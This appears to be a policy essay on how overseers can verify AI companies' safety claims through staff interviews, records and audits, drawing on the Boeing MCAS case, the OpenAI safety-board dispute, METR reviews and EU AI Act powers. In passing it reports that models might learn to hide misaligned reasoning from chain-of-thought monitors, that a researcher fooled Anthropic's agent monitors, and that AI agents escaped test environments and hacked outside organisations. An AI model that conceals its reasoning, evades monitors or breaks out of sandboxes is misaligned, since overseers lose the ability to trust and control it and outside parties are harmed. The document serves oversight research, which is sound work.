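The two engineers agree on every fact and disagree only about whether an indirect reward counts. The overseer still needs to check whether the third run continued from a copy saved during the second run. If so, the released model may have kept the habit of reasoning briefly, whereas the penalty never affected it if the third run started afresh. A length penalty doesn't target incriminating sentences, but it could lead a model to leave some out, so evaluators would want to know about it. Larkfield could fix the problem by writing that no reward depended on the content of the reasoning,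 and that an earlier run penalised its length.

The overseer should ask these follow-up questions before telling either engineer that a colleague disagrees. Contradictions that remain after the questions are much stronger evidence that the claim is false. Suppose the questions resolve 80% of honest contradictions but only 20% of those that arise because the claim is false. With the earlier figures, at least one unresolved contradiction among five people would raise the chance that the claim is false from 10% to 63%. Without follow-up, a contradiction would raise it only to 29%. The 80% and 20% are invented, but it is fairly safe to assume that unresolved contradictions are stronger evidence. If two engineers name the same run, week and file but still disagree about what the file did, different definitions or versions can no longer explain the disagreement.

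### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. Engineers first designed it to operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but in 2016 they extended it to low speeds. A group within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had to decide how much training airline pilots would need. The group did not know about the change and let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. In October 2018 and March 2019, two planes crashed after MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 346 people.

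In January 2021 the US Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution of Boeing. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots, whose job included dealing with the FAA group, had deceived the group about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. The department concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive at Boeing and noted that other employees had told different FAA officials about the wider use of MCAS.

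At least part of what the technical pilots told the regulator may have been a sincere error. One of them, Mark Forkner, had told the FAA group that MCAS operated only far outside normal flight. In November 2016 he used a simulator in which MCAS seemed to activate at low speed. He wrote to the other pilot that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the other pilot replied that nobody had told them. If that was true, both men had spent months honestly repeating a description that was out of date because Boeing's engineers had changed the system.

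Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud, arguing that he had learned the truth and then hidden it from the FAA group. In January 2017 he had reminded the group to delete MCAS from its report. His lawyers answered that engineers had kept him uninformed and that his messages described a faulty simulator. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. Prosecutors never charged the other pilot.

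The acquittal means the jurors did not find Forkner's guilt proven beyond reasonable doubt. It doesn't cancel Boeing's admission, but Forkner had no part in that admission and it proved nothing against him. Whether anyone deliberately deceived the FAA group therefore remains disputed, though the group clearly lacked information it needed.

#### What interviews could have found

An overseer who questioned several technical pilots separately in the summer of 2016 would probably have heard the same wrong answer from all of them. Their agreement would have looked like confirmation, but they would all have been relying on the same outdated description. The engineers who had changed MCAS could have given the right answer, and they probably had little reason to hide it, since Boeing was telling other FAA officials about the change.

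The useful comparison was therefore between the people who designed the system and the people who described it to the regulator. Within each group, everyone's account might have been fully consistent. The FAA could even have found the discrepancy without interviewing anyone at Boeing, if its own officials had compared what Boeing told each of them.

After November 2016, a better question for the technical pilots would have been, "Has anything you told us turned out to be wrong or out of date?" People who discover an honest mistake may keep quiet about it without saying anything false. Asked directly, Forkner would have had to either mention what he had seen in the simulator or deny having seen anything relevant. He might have replied that he thought the simulator was faulty, but the FAA group would then have known what to ask the engineers.

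A more widely shared error was the assumption in Boeing's safety assessment that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS within about four seconds. Many employees who relied on this figure probably believed it, because it followed standard guidance. But a committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had found the result catastrophic. If an overseer had asked people whether the assumption was reasonable, they might all have sincerely said yes. To learn of the simulator result, the overseer would have had to ask who had tested the assumption and then speak to that person.

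The people at Larkfield who answer the overseer's letters are in much the same position as Boeing's technical pilots. They may describe the reward code as it was when someone last explained it to them. The overseer should ask whoever last changed the code the same question, and ask everyone who answered for corrections a few weeks later. Companies don't always notice such errors themselves, as Anthropic's miscommunication over Opus 4 showed.

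### The dispute over OpenAI's safety board

OpenAI has a deployment safety board that reviews new models before release. In 2023, as the company was preparing to release GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster successor to GPT-4, someone inside the company compared two colleagues' accounts of a safety procedure. This is one of the few documented cases of such a comparison inside an AI company.

In May 2026, lawyers played Murati's recorded deposition at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), she said under oath that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing". Asked whether Altman had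 told her the truth, she said no. She made sure the model went through the board, to be safe.

Peters does not name the model, but other evidence identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever's memo included a section on the episode with screenshots of messages, including one in which Kwon told Murati he was "confused where sam got that impression". The episode was public before the trial. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* summarises a March 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article by Keach Hagey, in which OpenAI's top lawyer denied having said what Altman attributed to the legal department.

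Altman testified a week after the court heard Murati's deposition. Musk's lawyer named four former colleagues, including Murati and Sutskever, who had testified that Altman had lied to or misled them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it. He attributed his brief dismissal in November 2023 to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. When the lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so," according to Hairsine (2026), in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*. A representative of OpenAI has called the disagreement over GPT-4 Turbo "not a big deal". These general denials do not show what Altman remembers of the conversation with Murati.

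The trial did not settle who was right about the safety board. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, without ruling on their merits. Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled the question, because the claims concerned OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company.

| Question | What the evidence supports |
| --- | --- |
| Did Kwon's account differ from the one Murati attributed to Altman? | Well supported by Murati's sworn testimony and Kwon's message |
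| Did Altman tell Murati that lawyers had cleared the model? | Murati says so under oath, and Altman rejects the general charge that he misled colleagues |
| Did Altman know that this was untrue? | An allegation on which no court ruled in Musk's case |
| Did OpenAI's rules require the board to review this model? | Unclear, but Murati says she sent it to the board anyway |

#### One witness or several?

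Sutskever's memo and Murati's testimony amount to one witness and one written message, because Sutskever testified that all the screenshots in this section of his memo came from Murati. He also testified that he had never spoken to Kwon about the episode and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board. Mowshowitz presumes, without inside knowledge, that Murati was also a source for the *Wall Street Journal* article, so the article may not be independent evidence either. Sutskever himself testified that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

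Altman might have made an honest mistake. He might have heard a lawyer say the model was probably fine and mistaken this for a formal decision, or misremembered advice about a different model. Peters refers to the legal department as a whole, so Altman might also have meant a lawyer other than Kwon, though Sutskever's memo concerned Kwon's opinion in particular. Before showing Altman Kwon's message, an overseer could ask him which lawyer had advised him, when, about which model and in what words. The overseer could then question the lawyers and search for any written advice.

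A separate episode makes a simple misunderstanding somewhat less likely. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the same article, Altman claimed that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board of directors, found that it had approved only one. Toner's finding does not depend on Murati's account. But an executive who is habitually careless about approvals would produce the same pattern as one who lies about them, and the difference may not matter much to someone relying on the approvals.

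Murati's method is worth copying. If someone cites a colleague as the authority for skipping a safety procedure, checking with that colleague takes a single message. She also didn't need to know why the accounts differed before acting. Likewise, if two managers at Larkfield disagree about whether anyone had to inspect the reward code, the overseer can ask the company to inspect it now.

### When the dispute is about judgement

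Suppose Larkfield's system card also says that the risk of the model helping someone cause serious harm is "low". The overseer asks five safety researchers how likely such harm is within a year, and they answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 20%. If "low" means below 5%, the claim passes if the overseer uses the median (2%) but fails if they use the average (5.2%). Nobody has lied, and interviewing the five again will not show which figure is right.

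The overseer can still ask the researcher who said 20% to explain that estimate. The reason may be a fact the others don't know, such as a failed test, which the overseer can then check. But if all five have read the same results and still disagree, they probably differ about how far to trust the tests or what people will do with the model. Questioning them won't settle that kind of disagreement, though more research might.

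Interviews can show that a published statement concealed a disagreement. "We judge the risk to be low" may be a fair statement of management's view even if one researcher disagrees, but "Our safety team concluded that the risk is low" would mislead readers if two of its five members had objected in writing. The overseer can ask each researcher whether they saw the sentence before publication, whether they objected, and what happened to the objection. Because these questions are about events, the overseer can check the answers against old drafts and other people's accounts.

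Vague wording can make people who disagree appear to have agreed. *OpenAI #16* includes an account of Altman's plan in early 2024 for a huge computer-chip venture. According to that account, he told staff that safety teams had been "looped in", and Leike urged him in a message not to falsely suggest that they had approved the effort. "Looped in" might have been literally true if someone had told the teams about the plan. An overseer who heard that phrase should ask the teams what they were told, what they were asked to decide, and how they replied.

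#### Missing dissent in the records

Company records may not preserve dissent either. Mowshowitz also quotes a disputed account of an OpenAI board vote on the company's earlier "capped profit" structure. According to notes from the time, board member Holden Karnofsky voted against it because he thought it undervalued the nonprofit. After a lawyer warned that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further", the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI responded that several employees recalled him abstaining, and it provided the minutes.

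The minutes can't be used to check their own accuracy, and employees who had read them might remember an abstention only because the minutes recorded one. An overseer would do better to ask everyone who attended what Karnofsky said before showing them the notes or the minutes. If they remember him saying he could not support the structure in good faith, that would suggest he opposed it, though he could have said so and still abstained.

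Public displays of unity are even weaker evidence. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the first signature was Murati's, although she had given Sutskever much of the material for his memo. Sutskever also signed. Anyone who took each signature as support for Altman would have counted two of his best-informed critics as supporters.

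Murati's position may have been consistent, although Toner testified that she had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow". According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), Murati testified that Altman had at times deceived her, but that she still wanted him to remain chief executive and feared the company would fall apart. A person can think that a manager is untruthful and that removing him would be worse than keeping him. The letter gave her no way to express both opinions, whereas an interviewer could have asked about each separately.

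The lawyer's reported warning about Karnofsky's vote also suggests how an overseer should react to written objections. If Larkfield's staff learn that every recorded objection leads to an investigation, managers will have a reason to keep objections out of the records, and researchers may stop writing them down. The overseer could instead tell the company in advance that it expects some disagreement about any difficult release and will mainly look at how managers answered it. A file with two objections and a reasoned reply to each would then count in Larkfield's favour. If five researchers had assessed a powerful new model and recorded no disagreement, the overseer would have more reason to interview them separately.

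## How outside evaluators have questioned staff at AI companies

An outside evaluator needs the company's permission to speak to its staff, whereas Murati could check a colleague's account by messaging another colleague. In 2025 Anthropic let METR interview employees to check whether they agreed with the company's written statements, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published its review. In its published accounts of later reviews, METR describes written answers and says little about interviews. The most useful corrections so far have come from detailed follow-up questions and searches of training records.

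### METR's assurance checklist

An evaluator's test results depend on assumptions that only the developer can confirm. For example, a low score on a hacking test means little if staff trained the model to do badly on it. METR therefore sends the developer an assurance checklist.

METR first used a checklist in 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. The public version of the evaluation summarised the checklist, but METR redacted further details and specific wording, as Lucas Sato explained in an online discussion.

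On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of its report on "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model, acting by itself, contributes to a later catastrophe. METR asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions and briefly explain each answer. METR published the assumptions in full, but not Anthropic's answers.

One of the ten statements was that nobody knew of a reason for the model's chain of thought to look misleadingly clear or innocent. METR divided this into four narrower statements. One was that the model had received no negative reward directly on its chain of thought for reasoning about deception, cheating or other misbehaviour. Another was that nobody had directly optimised the reasoning to be understandable or to win human approval.

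These statements are more precise than Larkfield's "never rewarded or punished", but they still leave gaps. Larkfield's length penalty, which ignored the content of the reasoning, would probably not contradict either of them. A data filter that discarded transcripts with suspicious reasoning might not count as a "negative reward". The filter would be harder to reconcile with a third statement on the checklist, that the chain of thought came from pretraining and outcome-based reinforcement learning. An overseer who asked about only one of the three statements could miss the filter.

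Several of METR's assumptions concern what is "known" or "observed", and a company can honestly confirm those even if nobody has looked. METR guarded against this in its statement about deliberate underperformance by requiring Anthropic to confirm both that it had not seen the model do this at any point in training and that it had run monitoring that should have detected it. Every item on Larkfield's checklist would benefit from a similar condition.

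### One interview

After reading Anthropic's answers, METR asked to hold structured interviews with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal Slack for volunteers who knew the subject. METR could then contact the volunteers and other employees privately to arrange one-to-one interviews. By publication, METR had spoken to one person and noticed no substantial inconsistency between that person's beliefs and the company's answers.

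METR also talked to Anthropic staff on calls about its follow-up questions, but on those calls the staff were giving the company's answers. METR describes only the single interview as a check on whether an employee independently agreed with those answers.

By the earlier calculation, if a claim has a 10% chance of being false, one interview without a contradiction would lower that chance only to about 7.6%. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the interview a good way to calm fears that developers lie about their safety testing. Interviews could calm those fears if METR questioned enough people with the right knowledge. METR did not publish the interviewee's role, the questions it asked, or how many people volunteered.

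An open call is a poor way to choose interviewees. People who are proud of the company's work may be more likely to volunteer, although people with complaints might also come forward. Everyone also learns from the call that interviews are coming. METR's right to approach other employees privately was therefore more valuable than the open call, since METR could in principle have looked for the people who wrote the reward code.

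METR asked Anthropic to make the checklist available internally so that employees could read the company's answers. This is a sensible check, because hundreds of readers might include the one person who knows that an answer is wrong. But reading the answers also makes employees less useful as independent witnesses. Other overseers can easily avoid this conflict. An overseer at Larkfield could interview people first and circulate the company's answers a week later, with an address where anyone could send corrections.

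METR also asked whether anyone had reported concerns about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the risk report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage. This reply is mildly reassuring about deliberate wrongdoing but much less so about errors, because an employee who shares the company's mistaken belief would not know there was anything to report.

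### How a follow-up question exposed an error

Anthropic's checklist answers contained at least one error. The company first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for more detail about its extent, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

The request for detail probably worked because it was harder to answer from memory. A manager who believes that staff kept the reasoning out of training can call the pressure "negligible" without checking. Saying how much pressure there was and where it came from requires looking at how training worked. Larkfield's overseer could likewise follow "Did any reward code receive the reasoning?" with "Which environments did you check, and what share of episodes came from them?"

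Anthropic's correction is consistent with an honest mistake. The company blamed internal miscommunications and said that it had no strict policy against this kind of training pressure, so different teams may never have agreed on whether to avoid it. METR had little means of disproving the original answer, so a company determined to hide the problem could have repeated it. The correction is still only moderate evidence of good faith, because a dishonest company might also correct itself if it feared a leak.

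METR does not say whether its one interview covered this subject. If the interview did, and the employee had heard the same wrong account as everyone else, the employee's answers would have appeared to confirm the error.

The error mattered to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that a model might learn in training not to write down misaligned goals, and would then show very little sign of them. It classed this as a significant issue that created real uncertainty about the claim but did not overturn the main conclusion. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

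Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the report's drafting and review process supported changes to training meant to make the models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. METR's earlier draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and its final review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. Some issues in the final review were new, so Anthropic had addressed more of the original ones than the totals suggest.

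#### Later errors of the same kind

Anthropic's change of practice did not stop reasoning from leaking into training. The technical error that exposed reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes also affected Opus 4.6, whose risk report METR reviewed in February and March 2026. METR asked more than two dozen questions during that review, often with several rounds of replies. Its review doesn't mention the error, which Anthropic disclosed in April. If nobody at the company had found the error by March, interviewing more people would not have revealed it.

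OpenAI found a similar problem when it built a system to detect training on the chain of thought and ran it on past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Some graders, which are models that score other models' work, had been given the reasoning of the models they were scoring. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

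OpenAI argued that this had probably done little harm, because the grader's scores hardly depended on the reasoning and the models remained about as easy to monitor as before. Redwood Research mostly agreed but pointed out a possibility that these tests might miss. If a model had mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader had marked it down only then, the penalty would have applied to about one attempt in 67,000 overall. Training on such a large scale might still teach the model to stop mentioning that desire. Redwood Research put the chance that something like this had happened at perhaps 3%.

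Redwood Research struggled to judge an early draft of OpenAI's account because the draft lacked crucial information. OpenAI then added answers to Redwood's most important questions. As with METR and Anthropic, outsiders learned more by asking for specific facts than by asking whether the company stood by its conclusion.

An overseer could also ask Larkfield to run a test that Redwood Research suggested after the errors at Anthropic. Staff take a random sample of episodes, change only the reasoning, and compute the rewards again. If the rewards change more than they normally do between repeated scorings, the reward code must be receiving the reasoning. If they don't, the code may still receive the reasoning and ignore it, so someone should also inspect the code's input. Redwood Research guessed that one person could have set up a fairly reliable process for catching such faults in a couple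 of weeks. After the test, the overseer could focus the interviews on which episodes the sample left out and why.

### METR's reviews in 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes a review based on documents, an unredacted draft and written correspondence. It mentions no interviews with employees to check the company's answers. Anthropic still disclosed useful details in the correspondence, including that its automated scan for training environments that might encourage power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of environments, and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand.

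The review examined something close to staff interviews, which Anthropic had carried out itself. Anthropic surveyed 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software around it. It reported that none of them believed this, although three had originally answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

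Following up was reasonable, because the two engineers in the previous section also seemed to disagree until someone asked what they meant. But Anthropic selectively followed up with people whose answers implied a higher risk. An employee who misread the question the other way, and wrongly answered that success was unlikely, would not have been prompted to correct the answer. METR also worried that the five employees might have felt pressure to change their minds.

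METR looked at the survey again that spring. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then shared the survey's questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. The summaries gave METR no reason to suspect strong pressure, though it did not see the conversations themselves. They also showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question again. Anthropic had inferred from the conversation that this person "was clearly answering something different", which METR described as counting a missing response as a negative one.

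The survey form had problems. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought there was a 45% chance of success would have given the same answer as someone who thought it impossible. The form also described the survey as one of Anthropic's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a certain danger level, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and several months of public use without alarming reports.

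METR could have learned more by speaking to the five employees separately and asking each of them how they had understood the question, who contacted them afterwards, and what probability they would give now. Short interviews with all sixteen people would have been better still, because the eleven who gave reassuring answers might also have misunderstood the question.

#### Four companies and a questionnaire

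In February and March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together to find out whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to stop. The companies gave METR access to their best internal models and a wide range of non-public information. The report's executive summary does not say whether METR interviewed individual employees.

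Some of the evidence about chains of thought in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) came from companies' statements that they "did not intentionally train AI reasoning to look legible". Anthropic's accidental leaks would not contradict such a statement, because it covers only intentional training. METR also had information about how the models were built, which showed that they could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down, and it tested how well they performed without written reasoning. If a company's statement had been wrong, this other evidence could still have supported part of the conclusion.

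OpenAI later updated its answers to key parts of METR's questionnaire for an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR published in June 2026. METR again describes no staff interviews. It was reassured by OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought, its monitoring, and its willingness to share incidents in which models had misbehaved. An overseer should also ask for the latest scan, because the accidental grading of earlier models shows that a truthful answer about policy does not establish what the software did.

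As part of the four-company assessment, a METR researcher directly tested the software that monitors Anthropic's AI agents, rather than questioning staff about it. The researcher worked inside the company for several weeks, with access to internal systems, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, which stood in for a model's written reasoning. Comparing engineers' answers would not have produced this result, because those who built the monitors could have sincerely described them as reliable.

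Working inside a company could also improve later interviews, because a researcher learns who maintains which system and what staff call it. But someone who works alongside engineers for weeks may become reluctant to embarrass them. Larkfield's overseer could send one person to work with the training team and have a colleague who hasn't met the team conduct the interviews.

### Who controlled the interviews and the findings

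| Assessment | Interviews to check the company's answers | What the company could do about publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | One, from volunteers and other staff whom METR could contact | Review the text for confidential information; it made no changes |
| Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | None described | Redact or veto; METR reworded one minor issue |
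| Anthropic's section on automated research, spring 2026 | None described | Redact or veto; it redacted nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Not stated in the executive summary | Redact or anonymise its own information, or withdraw silently before approving its release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | None described | Review and approve the text |

These powers seem to have had little effect on the text of the single-company reviews. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to Anthropic's review in 2025 or OpenAI's in 2026. It still warned readers not to treat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. Such a right may affect what an evaluator chooses to write even if the company never uses it.

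METR obtained more independence for the Frontier Risk Report. The companies received a courtesy draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the report. METR acknowledged that its independence was still limited because it wanted to keep good working relationships with the companies. It was therefore slow to challenge redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also made few comparisons between companies.

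The right to withdraw silently would particularly damage an assessment based on interviews. Larkfield could allow five interviews, learn that two engineers had contradicted the system card, and leave before anyone outside knew about the interviews. Readers would then see reports mainly from companies whose interviews had gone well. METR had good reason to offer this right in a pilot, since the companies might not have joined without it. It would be fairer to readers to let a company withdraw only before the first interview, or to publish that it had withdrawn.

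METR's experience suggests some other terms to settle before Larkfield shares its first draft. Larkfield and the overseer could agree to complete eight interviews by a certain date, so that publication doesn't come after only one interview. The overseer could choose the interviewees from a list of everyone who worked on the reward code, and report how many people it approached and how many refused. Larkfield could remove trade secrets from the published findings, but the overseer could still say whether any redaction hid something that mattered to its conclusions.

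When Anthropic revised its Opus 4.6 report in response to criticism, METR published separate reviews of the original and the revision, and recommended that readers use the review of the original. Anyone can therefore see what Anthropic changed after an outsider had read the report. An overseer could similarly publish the first answer to an interview question alongside any correction.

Outside review is not yet routine even at Anthropic. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to help oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not.

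### How much deception an audit can withstand

METR's reviews mostly assumed that companies were answering in good faith. In 2025, for example, METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had effectively gone into training Opus 4 than its predecessor. Redwood Research considered how readers might treat such gaps in OpenAI's account. It found the account very reasonable if readers assume the missing evidence supports the company, somewhat weaker if they ignore any claim without published evidence, and not at all convincing if they assume the company selected its evidence to persuade.

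*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI assurance levels, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. The METR reviews are closer to the lower end of this scale, because the companies supplied most of the evidence and could restrict what METR published. METR has said much the same about its own work.

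Adding interviews would not raise an audit's level much unless the overseer chose the interviewees and could check their answers against records from outside the company. A label such as "level 2" would also be more informative if auditors published the number of interviews, since an audit with one interview could get the same label as an audit with 30.

#### Interviews under an international agreement

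Governments may one day agree to limit AI development and want to check that other countries are complying. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed that inspectors interview staff at AI companies as part of such checks. This would be harder than interviewing Larkfield's engineers, because a government that signed the agreement might be helping the company break it.

Baker and colleagues suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that colluding interviewees may struggle to lie convincingly. The experimental evidence is mixed. Unanticipated questions and staged disclosure have sometimes exposed lying groups, but in the alibi experiments, lying pairs agreed with each other more than honest pairs did. The liars were volunteers with little time to prepare, whereas a government could rehearse its engineers for months. The engineers would also know their own laboratory well and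 need to omit only one project.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is even less encouraging, because it took private conversations to expose coaching in factories and suppliers' records to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. Baker and colleagues may well be right that collusion is difficult, but the evidence doesn't show that it is difficult enough for inspectors to rely on.

A larger secret project should be easier for inspectors to detect, provided they can find the people working on it. Suppose a company has 400 technical staff, 40 of whom secretly work on a banned project, and each of the 40 has a 30% chance of giving it away in an interview. If inspectors interview ten staff at random, there is only about a 26% chance that anyone gives the project away, because most interviewees know nothing about it. If inspectors use records of computer use to find and interview ten of the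 40, the chance rises to 97%. These figures are invented and assume that the interviewees act independently, which a well-coached group would not. The example suggests that inspectors should analyse the records before choosing whom to question.

That order may be impossible if an agreement restricts research as well as large training runs. A large run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can look for. But someone can develop a banned training method on a whiteboard or in small experiments that resemble permitted work. Interviews would then matter more, because the researchers might be the only good source, but inspectors would have less evidence to check their answers against.

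Honest mistakes would also be more common. Two researchers on the same team could disagree about whether an experiment falls under the ban, just as Larkfield's engineers disagreed about whether a length penalty counts as punishing the chain of thought. Inspectors would do better to ask each researcher which experiments they ran last month, what they were trying to find out and who read the results. They could then compare the answers with each other and with any computing records, and decide for themselves whether the work was allowed.

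## What the law lets an overseer ask, and what it punishes

METR could interview Anthropic's staff only because Anthropic agreed. Governments can demand more, but as of early December 2026 the new AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly let them require companies to provide documents, access to models and written answers. None of these laws clearly lets an official pick five engineers and make each explain separately how they trained a model. The penalties for misleading an overseer are more developed. The European Commission can impose large fines on companies that mislead it, and someone who knowingly lies to a US federal official can go to prison.

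| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Compel staff interviews? | Choose who answers? | Get records first? | Punish a misleading answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules on models | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | No | No | Yes | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, rules on systems that a developer builds on its own model | In force, though many duties start later | Partly, during an inspection | Unclear | Yes | Up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher, plus daily penalties |
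| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No | No | Only certain reports | Up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, but takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No express power | No express power | Only certain reports | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| US false-statements law (18 U.S.C. 1001) | In force | No | No | No | Up to five years in prison |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Not promised | Not promised | Not promised | No |

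State attorneys general and federal prosecutors also have older, general powers, not listed in the table, to subpoena witnesses and documents when investigating suspected violations.

### The EU AI Act

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems, such as a chatbot that runs on one of those models. This matters for Larkfield because its claim is about how it trained a model, but the power to question staff is in the rules on systems.

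#### Written answers about a model

The European Commission may ask a developer for the documents it must keep about its model, and for any other information needed to assess compliance. It could probably ask Larkfield for every configuration file from the spring. But under its text of *Article 91*, the company's authorised representatives supply the information, or its lawyers on its behalf. If the Commission asks whether any reward code received the reasoning, it will get one agreed answer, however many engineers the lawyers consulted, and will have only records to compare it with, not other people's answers.

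The company is responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine and covers negligence as well as intent. If Larkfield's annual turnover were €3.65 billion, it could be fined up to about €110 million. Including negligence is sensible because many of the false statements described earlier seem to have been honest errors. The negligence rule also gives Larkfield's lawyers a reason to have someone inspect the reward code before they reply.

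If the written answers are insufficient, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate the model. According to the Commission's text of *Article 92*, the Commission may then demand access, including to source code. Before demanding access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. This could resemble an interview, but Article 92 gives the AI Office no say in whom the company sends.

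The procedural rules make it easier for an overseer to withhold evidence from the company. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can get as much access to a model as the developer's employees have. They can also make the company switch off logs that would show what they looked at, which partly solves the problem of Larkfield's computers recording an overseer's search. The company can't see the Commission's file until it receives preliminary findings, after which it has at least 21 days to respond in writing.

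Suppose a former contractor gives the Commission the configuration file dated 3 March. The Commission could ask Larkfield a general question about what its reward code receives, wait for the answer, and disclose the file later. This works less well if the file came from Larkfield itself, because a request for information must state its purpose and what information the Commission wants.

#### Questions to staff during an inspection

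The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, added a power to question staff. This power covers most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, officials inspecting such a company may ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers. They may also copy records, seal premises and order the company to keep its data.

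If the AI Office has formally ordered the inspection, it can impose daily penalties to obtain correct or complete answers. The company pays these, not the engineer who gave the answer. They can reach 5% of the company's average daily turnover, which for Larkfield is €500,000 a day.

It is unclear whether officials could use this power to compare engineers' accounts. The text doesn't specify whether they may speak to each person alone, or whether the company may put forward a spokesperson. Officials may enter premises only in the EU. If Larkfield has a sales office in Dublin but all its engineers work in San Francisco, the people on the premises may know nothing about reward code. The Act also allows remote inspections, but a court would probably have to decide whether an engineer in California must join a video call.

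The questions must also relate to the subject of the inspection. Most duties for high-risk AI systems don't start until December 2027 or later, so an official might struggle to connect a question about reward code to a duty that already applies to Larkfield's chatbot. Larkfield could argue that questions about training should be asked under Article 91, where its lawyers may answer.

EU competition inspectors have a similar power to question staff. When they question an employee who isn't authorised to speak for the company, the company gets time to correct or add to the answer. If the AI Office adopts this practice, it should keep the first answer along with the correction. For example, a change from "the maths environments sent everything" to "no environment was designed to send reasoning" would warrant a follow-up question.

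#### The expected investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The first large test of these powers may come soon. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. During the summer, the companies' AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

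The companies may argue that the Act doesn't cover what happened. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Constantin reported in October that lawyers disputed the Act's reach (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

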